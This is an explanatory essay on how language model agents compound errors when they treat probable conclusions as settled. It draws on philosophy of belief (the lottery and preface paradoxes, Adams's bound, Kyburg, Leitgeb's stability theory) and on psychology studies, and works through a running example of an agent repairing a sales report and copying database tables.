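# Compounding error when language model agents accept intermediate conclusions as settled

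## What it means for an agent to accept a conclusion

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It reasons in writing, acts through tools such as a database query or a computer command, reads the results, and repeats until it declares the task finished. A run is one attempt at a task. During a long run, the agent draws many conclusions and bases later ones on earlier ones. Most of these conclusions are only probable. If one is false, the steps that rely on it tend to go wrong too, which is called compounding error. The damage depends partly on how often the agent is wrong and partly on whether it still treats a doubtful conclusion as doubtful twenty steps later.

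Suppose an agent is investigating why a retailer's nightly sales report shows a total for Tuesday that is far too low. It reads the import job's log, notices that the input file is smaller than usual, and writes that the file is damaged. It then plans to import a fresh copy.

A model keeps no record of a run apart from text. What it can see when it produces its next output is its context, which includes its own earlier output, so the sentence about the file now sits there beside the log and the instructions. Many agents also copy conclusions into a memory store, a file or database that later steps, later runs or other agents can search. At step 30 the model reads "the input file is damaged" in much the same form as it reads a row count that came straight from the database. By then a summary may have replaced the log itself. Usually no probability stands next to the sentence, and if the model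 first wrote "probably", that word can drop out when the agent condenses its notes. (A language model does compute probabilities, but they are probabilities of the next fragment of text, and an ordinary agent loop does not file them beside the claims.)

### Credence, belief and acceptance

Philosophers distinguish several ways of holding a claim. A credence is a degree of confidence, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Categorical belief has no degrees; one believes the claim, disbelieves it or leaves it open. To accept a claim is to use it as a premise in reasoning and planning without carrying its uncertainty along. A working assumption is a claim that an agent has accepted for the rest of a task. Acceptance is the easiest of these to ascribe to a language model, because it shows in what the agent does next. If the agent bases every later plan on a file being damaged and never allows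 for it being intact, it has accepted that the file is damaged, whether or not models have beliefs.

The simplest way to derive belief from credence is to set a threshold. In the early 1990s the philosopher Richard Foley gave the name "Lockean thesis", after remarks in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, to the view that it is rational to believe a claim exactly when one's credence in it exceeds some threshold. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal version in which a reasoner's beliefs are all the sentences whose probability is at least λ. This λ has to be above 1/2, since otherwise the reasoner could believe both a sentence and its negation.

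Even with a high threshold, such beliefs do not always combine. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, the agent gives 0.8 to "the input file is damaged" and 0.8 to "the reporting script is sound", and the two are independent. It may believe each. It may not believe both together, because the probability of the pair is 0.64. What fails here is conjunction closure, the principle that whoever rationally believes A and believes B may also believe "A and B". (The preface paradox, about an author who believes every sentence in a book and also believes that the book contains a mistake, turns on the same failure.)

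The probabilist Richard Jeffrey pressed the older objection that thresholds discard useful information. Credences of 0.8 and 0.99 both become "believed", and anyone who later reads only the label cannot tell which it was. So why would a reasoner replace a credence with a label at all?

### Why a reasoner with limited time accepts claims

An agent accepts a doubtful conclusion mostly because leaving it open makes planning harder. An agent that keeps ten doubtful yes-or-no claims open has 1,024 combinations of answers to plan for. If it provisionally settles nine of them, only two combinations remain.

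In the early 1990s, the philosopher Michael Bratman described a person planning a building project who takes it for granted that the cost will be at the top of the estimated range. The person does not believe this, but it is a convenient and cautious premise for deciding how much to build now. If offered a bet on the actual cost, the same person would go back to the probabilities. L. Jonathan Cohen, another philosopher of that period, likewise treated acceptance as a policy about which premises to use, which one can adopt without feeling that the claim is true. Acceptance is legitimate on both accounts, and on Bratman's it holds only for a particular purpose. When an agent's conclusion is written in its context, the sentence does not include that limit. "The input file is damaged" may have been a fair premise for choosing what to try first, but a later step can use it as a premise for deleting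 the original file.

Qiu, Luu and Stocker, in *Benefits of Commitment in Hierarchical Inference*, simulated an observer estimating a quantity from a noisy measurement, with the quantity drawn from one of two overlapping categories. One version of the observer averaged over both categories, weighting each by its probability. The other picked the more likely category and made its estimate as if that category were certain. Given the same information, averaging always had the smaller squared error overall. Committing did better for values well away from the boundary between the categories, where (in one setting) the observer had at least an 81 per cent chance of picking the right category, and worse for values near the boundary.

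The result changed when Qiu and colleagues added noise after the choice of category, like the noise a measurement picks up in working memory. With enough of this late noise, the committed observer could do better overall than the averaging observer, because it had chosen while the evidence was fresh. An agent that has replaced the import log with a summary is in a somewhat similar position, and the conclusion it drew with the log in view may be the best trace of the log it has left. But the averaging observer in these simulations had only the degraded measurement to work from. An observer that recorded the probability of each category before the noise set in, and used it correctly, would do at least as well as the committed observer, because it would have all the same information and more. A software agent can record a probability in a few characters of text.

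### One conversion in numbers

Suppose that, given everything in the log, the probability that the input file is damaged is 0.8. If it is damaged, importing a fresh copy fixes the sales report with probability 0.9. If the file is sound the fault lies somewhere else, and the re-import fixes the report with probability 0.1, perhaps by clearing a stuck job. The chance of a fix is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

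An agent that has accepted the damage as settled replaces 0.8 with 1 and drops the second term, which gives 0.9. It expects the repair to fail one time in ten, but the repair will fail about one time in four.

If a claim has probability p, and the plan works with probability a when the claim is true and b when it is false, then an agent that accepts the claim overestimates the plan's chance of success by (1 − p) × (a − b), here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Accepting a claim therefore causes little error when the claim is nearly certain, or when the plan would work about as well if the claim were false. An agent can safely accept that the file came from the usual server if nothing it intends to do depends on that.

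An agent that calculates the probability correctly still fails 26 times in 100, because keeping track of accumulated risk does not remove it. A perfect reasoner would face the same probabilities and differ only in knowing them. If the agent must then rebuild the week's summary tables, and this works nine times in ten when the report is right, the chance of getting through both stages is about 0.67. That chance falls with every further stage that can go wrong.

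Accepting a conclusion also does harm because the agent stops accounting for the risk that it is wrong. Suppose the agent could find out whether the file is damaged by comparing it with the shops' own copy, and that if the file proved sound, a search for another cause would succeed with probability 0.6. Checking first takes one command and raises the chance of a fix from 0.74 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. An agent that has accepted the damage would see no value in the check, since the result could only confirm what it already takes for granted.

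The gap widens if the agent re-imports the file and the sales report is still wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, the probability that the file was damaged drops from 0.8 to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. A reasoner that had kept the 0.8 would now look for another cause. An agent that took the damage as a working assumption could only explain the failure as the one case in ten where re-importing a damaged file doesn't work, so importing it again would seem sensible.

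Accumulated risk and unregistered risk both lower the success rate of long runs, so an observer cannot tell from a low success rate which of them is responsible. The remedy for accumulated risk is to make steps more reliable or take fewer of them, whereas unregistered risk depends on what the agent writes down and when it rechecks its conclusions.

### People who treat the likeliest case as certain

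Psychologists noticed this conversion in people long before language model agents existed, and some of the early interest was military. In *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, Johnson and Halpin (1974) considered an analyst who uses reports of enemy activity to infer the posture of the enemy's striking force, then uses the posture to infer a set of indicators, and finally uses the indicators to infer the likely course of action (attack, defend or withdraw). The correct procedure is a longer version of the sum that gave 0.74. At every stage, the analyst sums over all the intermediate possibilities, each with its own weight. Each stage also dilutes the evidence, so a report that looks like strong evidence about the force's posture may count for little in predicting the course of action.

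In one experiment from that programme, intelligence officers judged a series of 50 messages, and a computer added up the judgments for some of the officers. The aided officers tended to give a higher probability to the course the enemy took in the exercise, and they identified it earlier. Johnson and Halpin were cautious about this result because the participants were given the probabilities for the intermediate stages ready-made.

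Without guidance, people seem not to sum over the possible intermediate events when they reason in stages. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973), in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*, defined such inference as a series of steps in which "the output of each previous stage becomes the input to the next stage", which could also describe an agent's loop. They hypothesized that people carry forward only their best guess. According to Dewitt, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty*, the 1973 work showed that people often turn their first estimate into a yes or no before using it at the next stage, treating the most likely intermediate event as certain.

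Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, reviewed several laboratory studies of this kind of task and reported that people's final probabilities were consistently more extreme than the correct ones. Their example of the task is a physician who diagnoses from the state of a patient's lungs but has to infer that state from the sound of a thumped chest. The finding somewhat surprised researchers, because in many one-stage tasks people err in the other direction and draw too little from their data. Slovic and colleagues report that researchers traced the extremity to the best-guess strategy, which does not account for how unreliable the data are.

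In a later set of experiments, *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015) told people about a lake that had lost two species, a fish and a crayfish. One kind of snail could explain both losses, and so could two other kinds acting together, but most people find a single cause more convincing. The participants then estimated the probability of a new effect, bacterial growth, which each explanation would cause either "usually" or "occasionally". Someone who weighs both explanations should raise the estimate whenever either one makes bacteria more likely. The means below, on a scale from 0 to 100, cover this story and two similar ones.

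| Simpler explanation leads to the new effect | Other explanation leads to the new effect | Mean estimate, experiment 1 | Mean estimate, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| occasionally | occasionally | 50.7 | 60.2 |
| usually | occasionally | 71.7 | 70.6 |
| occasionally | usually | 48.5 | 59.3 |

Participants' estimates moved a good deal when the consequences of their preferred explanation were changed, but not detectably when the consequences of the other explanation were changed. This might have been reasonable in experiment 1, where participants only had to pick an explanation and may have thought the alternative hardly possible. Experiment 2 rules out this justification because participants first gave each explanation a probability. The 72 people in the main analysis gave the less likely explanation 34 per cent on average, yet on the next page they estimated the new effect as if they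 had given it zero.

In experiment 2, the change to the preferred explanation, which had a weight of about 66 per cent, shifted the mean by about 10 points. A change of the same size to the other explanation should therefore have shifted it by about 5 points, but the observed shift was about 1 point in the wrong direction. Five points is a small effect to detect in answers that varied so widely. When Johnson and colleagues compared each person's answers with the correct value computed from that person's own ratings, the shortfall was statistically significant, but the Bayes factor, which measures how far data favour one hypothesis over another, was only 1.43, which is weak support. The case rests more on later work by the same three psychologists, Johnson, Merchant and Keil. *Belief digitization* found the pattern across eight studies.

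People do not always round a probable claim up to certain. Dewitt and colleagues gave 225 people the records of two early-warning tests for cancer, a blood test and a scan, and then a new patient on whom the tests disagreed. The blood test had the better record for the kind of result it had just given, and the correct probability that it was right about this patient was about 61 per cent. As nobody yet knew which test had erred, the right response was to trust both a little less. Instead, the most common responses were to trust the blood test more and the scan less, as though the blood test had already turned out to be right, or to change nothing. Dewitt and colleagues interpret both as answers to a yes-or-no question, given by people with different thresholds for saying yes. If that is correct, a reasoner who refuses to accept a claim too early may simply ignore the evidence for it, and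 so also fail to keep track of how probable it is.

People can do the calculation, however. In the last of their 2015 experiments, Johnson and colleagues gave one group the probabilities of the two possibilities and described the rest in words. This group still neglected the less likely possibility. Another group received all four numbers the sum requires and used them. In the sales example those numbers are 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, and an agent that has written only "the input file is damaged" has none of them in its context.

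## The preface paradox in a hundred-step plan

Suppose the agent that worked on the sales report now has to copy the retailer's 100 data tables into a new database and then delete the old one. At each step, it copies one table, compares a sample of rows with the original, and writes that the copy is sound. Each conclusion has a probability of 0.99, so after step 100 the agent has good reason to believe each one. It also has good reason to believe that at least one is false, because reviewers found a bad copy in about two out of three earlier jobs of this size. The remaining step, deleting the old database, is safe only if all 100 copies are sound.

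Philosophers have argued about sets of beliefs like this one since around 1960, mostly by way of two examples, a lottery and a book.

### The lottery and the book

Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox at a logicians' meeting in 1959 and first printed it in 1961. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, quotes a version that Kyburg wrote in 1970. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999, and if a high probability is ever enough to justify accepting a statement, it is enough here. The same goes for every other ticket. By conjunction closure, someone who accepts that ticket 1 will lose and that ticket 2 will lose may accept that both will. Repeating this step for all million tickets leads them to accept that no ticket will win, while they also accept that one will.

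Kyburg concluded that conjunction closure does not hold for rational belief, or holds only within limits, and he called the habit of insisting on it "conjunctivitis".

In 1964, David Makinson, a graduate student who knew nothing of Kyburg's work, came across a similar puzzle in a mathematics textbook. In the preface, R. L. Wilder thanked his colleagues and added that the errors in the book were not their fault, which implied that there were errors. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a writer whose book makes the assertions s₁ to sₙ. The writer believes each assertion, but also believes that they are not all true, because readers have found mistakes in the writer's earlier books. The writer has good grounds for each of these n + 1 beliefs and knows that they cannot all be true. Makinson concluded that the writer "is being rational though inconsistent."

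In 1965, Makinson tentatively proposed that a single belief or a whole set of beliefs can be called rational, and that the example shows only that each belief is rational. On this view, the set is not rational, and the writer would have to change some of the beliefs to make it so. Makinson is more lenient in the 2012 article, where he suggests that a person may reasonably keep beliefs known to conflict, provided that the conflict involves many beliefs and removing it would be very burdensome.

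The table-copying job can resemble either the lottery paradox or the preface paradox. If the agent knew that a disk fault had ruined exactly one copy, but not which one, its situation would be like a lottery with 100 tickets, and "all 100 copies are sound" would be certainly false. If it knows only the record of earlier jobs, its situation is like that of the preface writer, and the same sentence is improbable but could be true.

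### How doubts add up

"All 100 copies are sound" follows validly from the agent's 100 conclusions: if they are all true, so is the sentence. In the 1960s the logician Ernest Adams recognized how much doubt a valid argument can pass on from its premises. Call one minus the probability of a claim its uncertainty, u. If premises A₁ to Aₙ entail a conclusion C, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ).

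Since the argument is valid, C can be false only if at least one premise is false. So u(C) is no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is no greater than the sum on the right, because the sum includes the probability of every such situation at least once (three times if three premises are false).

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the case of two premises, A and B, with two broken matches that lie lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. The matches have lengths 0.9 and 0.8, which represent the probabilities of A and B. Their overlap represents the probability that both premises are true. Wherever the matches lie in the box, they overlap by at least 0.7, because their lengths add up to 1.7, and by at most 0.8, the length of the shorter match.

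As premises are added, the lowest possible probability that they are all true shrinks, and it can fall to zero once their uncertainties add up to 1. Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that no tighter bound is possible when the conclusion depends on every premise, because some assignment of probabilities always reaches this one. If each premise has uncertainty ε, the guaranteed minimum reaches zero at 1/ε premises, which is 100 for an agent that is 99 per cent sure of each conclusion.

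If n premises each have probability p, the probability that all are true is at most p and at least 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative. If the premises are independent, it is pⁿ.

| Premises | Worst case | Independent | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 100 at 0.99 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

Two premises at 0.99 would leave a range of only 0.98 to 0.99. In *Degradation in Probability Logic*, Wallmann and Kleiter examine how adding premises widens the range in several other forms of argument, an effect they call degradation.

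### Which kinds of dependence help

A flawless result is most likely if all the agent's errors would have a single cause. For example, if the agent made every copy with one script that has a 1 in 100 chance of garbling them all, the probability that all the copies are sound is 0.99. The worst case is the disk fault that ruins exactly one copy. In general, a flawless result is more likely when errors occur together and less likely when they exclude one another. For two claims, Makinson gives the uncertainty of "A and B" as exactly u(A) + u(B) minus the probability that both are false.

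However the errors are related, though, the average number of bad copies is one, since 100 × 0.01 = 1. Dependence only changes how the bad copies are spread over the possible outcomes. A shared cause therefore helps a plan that needs every conclusion to be right, but hurts a plan that could survive two or three mistakes but not a hundred. It is also easier to check for, because one test of the script covers all the tables.

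Conclusions in a plan often also depend on one another because each builds on the one before. If each of the hundred conclusions has a probability of 0.99 given that all the earlier ones are true, multiplying these conditional probabilities gives 0.37 for the whole chain, without assuming independence. (Adams and Levine note that products of this kind can replace the sum of uncertainties when the premises are conditional statements.) If one mistake also makes everything after it wrong, the hundredth conclusion itself has a probability of only 0.37, but an agent that has accepted the first 99 will put it at 0.99. Measured success rates on long tasks need not fall this way, because agents notice and repair some of their errors.

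A conclusion that does not need all of its premises is much safer. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 say they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, although this follows from the answers, and fairly safe to conclude that at least 600 are. They prove that if each of n premises has uncertainty ε, the conclusion "more than a of them are true" has an uncertainty of at most

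ε / (1 − a/n).

On average nε premises are false, and the conclusion fails only if at least n − a are. A count that averages nε reaches at least n − a with probability at most nε/(n − a), which is the same expression. For the 100 tables, the uncertainty of "more than 90 copies are sound" is at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, however the errors depend on one another. If the errors are independent, it is below one in ten million. The agent can report this claim to the retailer with some confidence, but that claim does not make the deletion safe.

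### When probable beliefs contradict one another

So far, the difficulty has been that the conjunction is improbable. In the paradoxes, the beliefs also cannot all be true. Whether a Lockean reasoner ends up with such a set of beliefs depends on the threshold for belief. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, used versions of both paradoxes to chart how belief relates to degrees of confidence.

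Take m beliefs that cannot all be true. At least one of them is false in every possible situation, so the average number of false ones is at least 1, and that average equals the sum of their uncertainties. A reasoner with threshold λ believes only claims whose uncertainty is at most 1 − λ. The sum is then at most m(1 − λ), and the m beliefs can conflict only if

m(1 − λ) ≥ 1, that is, λ ≤ 1 − 1/m.

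A threshold above 1 − 1/m therefore rules out every conflict among m or fewer beliefs. For three beliefs, it must be above 2/3. For 100 conclusions together with the belief that one of them is false, m is 101 and the threshold must be above 0.9901. No threshold short of 1 works for every m, because a lottery with enough tickets produces a conflict at any lower threshold.

A threshold of 0.99 is just below 0.9901, so a conflict is possible, but only if the errors hardly ever coincide. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one copy is bad is 0.63, which is too low for an agent with a threshold of 0.99 to believe it until there are 459 tables. With a threshold of 0.95 and conclusions at 0.95, 59 tables are enough. The strict agent with 100 tables therefore has consistent beliefs but still may not combine them. Closure is its only problem, and a higher threshold would make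 that problem worse unless its conclusions also became more probable.

### Giving up conjunction closure

Kyburg, Foley and David Christensen deny that rational belief has to obey conjunction closure. Christensen holds that logic constrains a rational person's credences, through the laws of probability, but does not constrain categorical beliefs in a comparable way.

At step 100, an agent can keep all 100 conclusions without inferring that every copy is sound. Such an agent can still use the conclusions one or a few at a time. If a manager asks for last month's sales in one region, the agent answers from the copy of the relevant table. But it does not delete the old database, because the deletion relies on all 100 conclusions at once.

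Critics reply that this gives up too much, because people hold beliefs in order to reason from several of them together, as they do in a plan. If a person may keep beliefs that conflict, pointing out a contradiction no longer seems to give that person a reason to change anything. Classical logic adds to the problem, because any statement follows from an inconsistent set.

This objection is much weaker when many beliefs conflict than when a few do. If three beliefs conflict, their uncertainties add up to at least 1, so at least one of them has a probability of 2/3 or less and the reasoner has to give something up. If 101 beliefs conflict, the same sum shows only that at least one has a probability of about 0.99 or less, which the reasoner already knew. Deriving an arbitrary statement from the 101 beliefs would require all of them as premises, and Adams's bound would then guarantee nothing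 about the conclusion. Makinson therefore proposes to keep conjunction as a "lossy" rule, comparable to the compression of a digital image. Each use loses a little probability, which is tolerable if the premises start well above the required standard and the reasoner seldom applies the rule. Edgington makes the related point that people who recognize only belief, disbelief and neither, without degrees of belief, cannot explain why combining two beliefs is nearly harmless and combining a million is not.

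Wheeler (2005) argues in *On the structure of rational acceptance* that a satisfactory solution to both paradoxes should be able to represent the acceptance of less-than-certain statements and supply a logic in which whatever follows from accepted statements is itself acceptable. Lossy conjunction does not meet the second requirement, because it limits the loss without preventing it. An agent can manage without such a logic if it keeps a probability beside each conclusion, or even a count of how many conclusions a result relies on. Without either record, it cannot tell when it has combined too many conclusions.

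### Keeping closure and believing less

A reasoner who wants to keep closure has to change their beliefs. Makinson lists three ways the book's writer can do this, and the agent has the same three options.

The writer can drop the belief that the book contains errors, but Makinson objects that this ignores experience. An agent that did the same at step 100 would conclude that all 100 copies are sound and delete the old database. An agent that treats every sentence in its context as true also rules out errors, without deciding to. Early researchers on uncertain reasoning in AI, including Makinson, tended to recommend that reasoners with little time treat an accepted conclusion as if it had a probability of 1 until something forces them to give it up. Makinson now finds this policy too coarse. It brings back the lottery paradox, and if accepted conclusions count as certain, it is unclear why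 further information should ever weaken them.

The writer can also cut assertions until the rest are safe together, which makes for a very slim book. If the agent wants a probability of 0.95 that everything it believes about the copies is true, it can believe five of its 100 conclusions. (The worst case and independence give the same number here.)

A cut of this sort can also follow from the probabilities themselves. Flaminio and colleagues prove that a set of Lockean beliefs is closed under logical deduction exactly when it contains a strongest belief that leaves open only possibilities that are each more probable than everything it rules out combined. If the agent had copied only ten tables, with independent errors, "all ten copies are sound" would leave open one possibility, with a probability of 0.904, and rule out the remaining 0.096. At a threshold of 0.9, the agent could believe it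 along with each of the ten conclusions. With 100 tables, "all the copies are sound" fails the condition because it has a probability of 0.37 and rules out 0.63. "At most one copy is bad" also fails because it leaves open the possibility that table 7 alone is bad, which has a probability of 0.004, while it rules out 0.26. As the number of bad copies allowed increases, the first belief to pass is that the 100 copies are not all bad. Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory also keeps closure by fitting the threshold to the probabilities.

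An agent that follows this policy at step 100 reports that each copy is probably sound, treats none of the conclusions as settled, and leaves the old database alone.

In 1963 Kyburg objected to the extreme form of this caution, the view that one should accept only what is certain, because it would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world. The agent's policy is less strict, but with 100 tables it leaves the agent with almost no beliefs about the copies. Defenders of the policy can reply that one can act on a claim without believing it. Edgington's example is a patient whose disease has one known treatment, with no ill effects and a success rate of 40 per cent. The patient does not believe that the treatment will work but has every reason to take it. Similarly, an agent can use table 7 to answer a question while assigning a probability of 0.99 to that copy being sound. The reply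 is correct, but it requires the agent to reason with probabilities again, and the agent had accepted conclusions to avoid planning for every combination of open claims.

The last option is to revise the whole book repeatedly, which Makinson recommends for as long as the effort is bearable. Suppose the agent rechecks every copy, and each round finds and repairs nine in ten of the remaining errors. If errors are independent, one round raises the probability that all 100 copies are sound from 0.37 to about 0.90, a second raises it to 0.99, and a third adds less than one percentage point. Each round takes another 100 comparisons. The first round is clearly worth doing before an irreversible deletion, but an agent that no longer believes some copy is bad would see no reason to start it.

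### Accepting a claim relative to the stakes

Kyburg also worked out a way for a reasoner to treat a claim as true for some decisions and not for others. His *Full Belief* starts from the idea that people believe a claim if they act as if it were true. Isaac Levi and Sidney Morgenbesser had raised a serious objection to that idea. If a claim could conceivably be false, no sane person would accept a bet that gives them a trivial prize if it is true and death if it is false. On this account, then, no sane person believes any such claim.

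Kyburg responds by limiting the range of stakes. A person accepts a claim at 99 to 1 if they act as though it were true whenever the possible loss is less than 99 times the possible gain. A probability of 0.99 is enough, because the expected gain then exceeds the expected loss throughout that range. Someone who accepts at 99 to 1 that the car will start this afternoon will act on a plan that earns $1 if the car starts and loses $50 if it does not. If the possible loss is $200, the same person has to consider the probability itself, and should go ahead only if the car is more than 99.5 per cent likely to start.

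Whether to act on a probable conclusion depends on the ratio of loss to gain, not the size of the stakes. Kyburg imagines a drug that is 80 per cent likely to be nontoxic and that cures a disease which kills nearly all the children who catch it but hardly any pigs. One would give the drug to sick children but not to sick pigs, even though more is at stake with the children.

Acceptance of this kind does not obey conjunction closure either. For example, one should accept at 5 to 1 that the next roll of a die will not be a one, and at 5 to 1 that it will not be a two, but only at 2 to 1 that it will be neither. More generally, if an agent relies on k conclusions together, each with an uncertainty of 0.01, Adams's bound says their joint uncertainty is at most k/100, so the agent may accept them together at odds of (100 − k) to k. Those odds are 49 to 1 for two conclusions, 9 to 1 for ten, and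 even for fifty, while for a hundred the bound supports no odds.

At step 100, the agent treats each copy as sound for everyday purposes but calculates separately whether to delete the old database. If it has reason to think the errors are independent, it can use 0.37 as the probability that every copy is sound. Deletion is then worthwhile only if a lost table would cost less than about 58 per cent of what the retailer saves by closing the database. A lost table would probably cost far more than that, so the agent keeps the database or rechecks the copies before deleting it.

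Acceptance saves an agent some effort even though the agent has to know a claim's probability to know which stakes the claim is good for. The agent estimates the probability once, and afterwards only has to compare the stakes of each decision with a fixed limit. Kyburg also keeps two bodies of accepted statements, one that serves as evidence and one of practical certainties that are highly probable on that evidence. A practical certainty can be dropped when the evidence changes, but a statement that counts as its own evidence cannot, because its probability is 1. To follow Kyburg, the agent would store the results of its row comparisons separately from the sentence "the copy of table 7 is sound", and write "99 to 1" beside that sentence.

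## When the stability theory lets an agent treat a claim as settled

In *The Stability Theory of Belief*, the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb (2014) looked for a rule that keeps conjunction closure and still allows belief in claims that are less than certain. His rule ties belief to how well a claim's probability holds up when new information arrives. Even a high probability can be fragile. In Kyburg's million-ticket lottery, "ticket 1 will lose" is nearly certain, but its probability drops to one half for anyone who learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. Fragility matters for a working assumption because an agent that accepts a claim at step 5 will read many more results before it finishes.

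### The Humean thesis

Leitgeb's central principle is the Humean thesis, named after David Hume, who described belief as a firm and steady way of conceiving an idea. Under this thesis, a rational reasoner believes a claim exactly when the claim's probability stays above a threshold r, where r is at least 1/2, given anything the reasoner does not believe to be false.

This looks circular, since it explains beliefs by way of other beliefs. The circle disappears if one starts from the conjunction of everything the reasoner believes. Call that conjunction K. The thesis then requires K to be a stable proposition, which means that

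P(K | E) > r

for every E that is consistent with K and has a probability above zero. The reasoner believes K and whatever follows from K, and nothing else. Conjunction closure comes for free: if A follows from K and B follows from K, then "A and B" follows from K too.

For a threshold of 1/2 and a finite list of possibilities, there is a simple test for stability. Consider which evidence would hurt K most. It has to be consistent with K, so it must leave at least one of K's possibilities open. The most damaging evidence leaves open only the least probable of them, w, together with everything outside K. Given that evidence, the probability of K is

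P(w) / (P(w) + P(not-K)),

which is above 1/2 exactly when P(w) is greater than P(not-K). Any other consistent evidence keeps more of K or less of what lies outside it. So K is stable exactly when each possibility in K is more probable than everything outside K together. For a higher threshold the margin has to be larger. At r = 0.9, each possibility in K must be more than nine times as probable as everything outside.

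### Four causes of one fault

A month after the first fault, the total in the retailer's sales report is again far too low. The log leaves four possible causes. The agent assigns a probability of 0.60 to a damaged input file, 0.25 to an error in the reporting script, 0.10 to a full disk and 0.05 to a wrong date setting.

| Claim | Least probable cause it leaves open | Everything it rules out | Lowest probability after consistent evidence | Stable at 1/2? |
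|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | yes |
| File or script | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.63 | yes |
| File, script or disk | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.67 | yes |
| File or disk | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | no |
| Script | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | no |

The strongest stable claim is that the file is damaged, and the theory lets the agent treat it as settled even though its probability is only 0.60. If the agent later rules out the script or the disk, that claim becomes more probable.

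Stable claims form a chain in which each one follows from every stronger one. If two stable claims each left open a possibility that the other ruled out, each of those possibilities would have to be more probable than the other, which is impossible. The Humean thesis allows the agent to take any claim in the chain as its strongest belief. An earlier version of Leitgeb's theory requires the strongest claim in the chain, so the agent believes as much as stability permits. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski, 2025) calls this version the stability rule.

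The chain also links the theory to the Lockean thesis. As Mierzewski explains, Leitgeb showed that a reasoner satisfies the Humean thesis exactly when it satisfies the Lockean thesis with a threshold equal to the probability of a stable proposition. Here the agent could use a threshold of 0.60, 0.85 or 0.95 and believe everything at least that probable. It could not use 0.75, because it would then believe both "file or script", which has a probability of 0.85, and "anything but the script", which has exactly 0.75. Together these imply that the file is damaged, which has a probability of only 0.60. The agent therefore works out the Lockean threshold from its probabilities, whereas it sets the standard r beforehand.

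The agent also believes "file or disk" because it follows from "file", although the table shows that "file or disk" is not stable. If the agent learned that the cause was the script or the disk, the probability of "file or disk" would fall from 0.70 to 0.29. The Humean thesis excludes this evidence because it contradicts the agent's belief that the file is damaged. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) gives a similar example to distinguish the stability of a single claim from stability relative to everything a reasoner believes.

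That exemption matters when a repair fails. Suppose, as before, that importing a fresh copy works nine times in ten if the file is damaged and one time in ten if it is not. "The file is damaged and the import will work" has a probability of 0.54, more than all the other combinations together, so the agent believes that as well. If the import then fails, the failure contradicts this belief, and the theory does not protect the old belief about the file. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of damage is now 0.06 / 0.42, or about 0.14. An agent that follows the theory has to reopen the question, and it needs the original probabilities to do so.

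### Dividing one cause into two

A file can be damaged before the upload or during it. Suppose the agent lists these as two causes, each with a probability of 0.30, and changes nothing else. The claim that the file is damaged still has a probability of 0.60, but it now fails the test because each of the two possibilities it leaves open is less probable than the possibilities it rules out, which total 0.40. The strongest stable claim is now "file or script", at 0.85.

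If the agent found that the upload had gone through without errors, the probability of damage would fall to 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43, even though the finding is consistent with damage. An agent that had listed damage as a single cause could not have represented this finding, so its belief seemed stable because its list left out the evidence that could change it.

Conversely, if the agent asks only whether the file is damaged, yes or no, any probability above 1/2 makes the answer stable. An agent can therefore settle nearly any question by describing it coarsely, and it may do so without noticing, because it cannot list a cause it has not thought of. The slides of *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* describe stable propositions as those with "stably high probabilities under salient suppositions". Which suppositions are salient depends on the reasoner and the situation, so a person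 or some part of the agent's software has to decide how finely to divide the causes before the theory yields an answer.

### Sixty-eight steps and sixty-nine

Take a plan of 68 independent steps, each of them correct with a probability of 0.99. The possibilities are all the patterns of right and wrong steps. "All 68 are correct" leaves one pattern open, with a probability of

0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.505,

and rules out the remaining 0.495. It passes the test. The agent may believe that the whole plan is correct, and therefore that each step is.

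With one more step, the probability is 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.4998, and the agent can no longer treat the claim as settled. Patterns with fewer mistakes are more probable, and a stable claim that leaves one pattern open must also leave open every pattern that is at least as probable. So the only claims that could still be stable have the form "at least m steps are correct".

"At least 68 are correct" has a probability of 0.85, but it still fails. It allows the possibility that step 7 alone is wrong, which has a probability of only 0.005, while the possibilities it rules out have a total probability of 0.15. Lowering m as far as 3 does not help. Each pattern with one more mistake than the claim allows is 99 times less probable than the least probable pattern it allows. But there are always at least 2,346 of these excluded patterns, so together they are more than 23 times as probable as that allowed pattern.

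The first candidate to pass is m = 2. A pattern with exactly two correct steps has a probability of 0.99² × 0.01⁶⁷. "At least two are correct" rules out the 69 patterns with one correct step and the single pattern with none. Without the common factor of 0.01⁶⁷, the comparison is

0.99² = 0.9801 against 69 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01² = 0.6832.

So the strongest stable claim about a 69-step plan is that at least two of the steps are correct. For plans of 99 steps or more, that claim is no longer stable, and the agent may believe only that at least one step is correct, as with the hundred copied tables.

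The extra step lowers the plan's chance of success by half a percentage point, yet the agent loses its belief in all 69 steps, including step 7, which still has a 0.99 probability of being correct. This abrupt loss of belief comes from the theory, and agent designers should not read it as a sudden change in risk.

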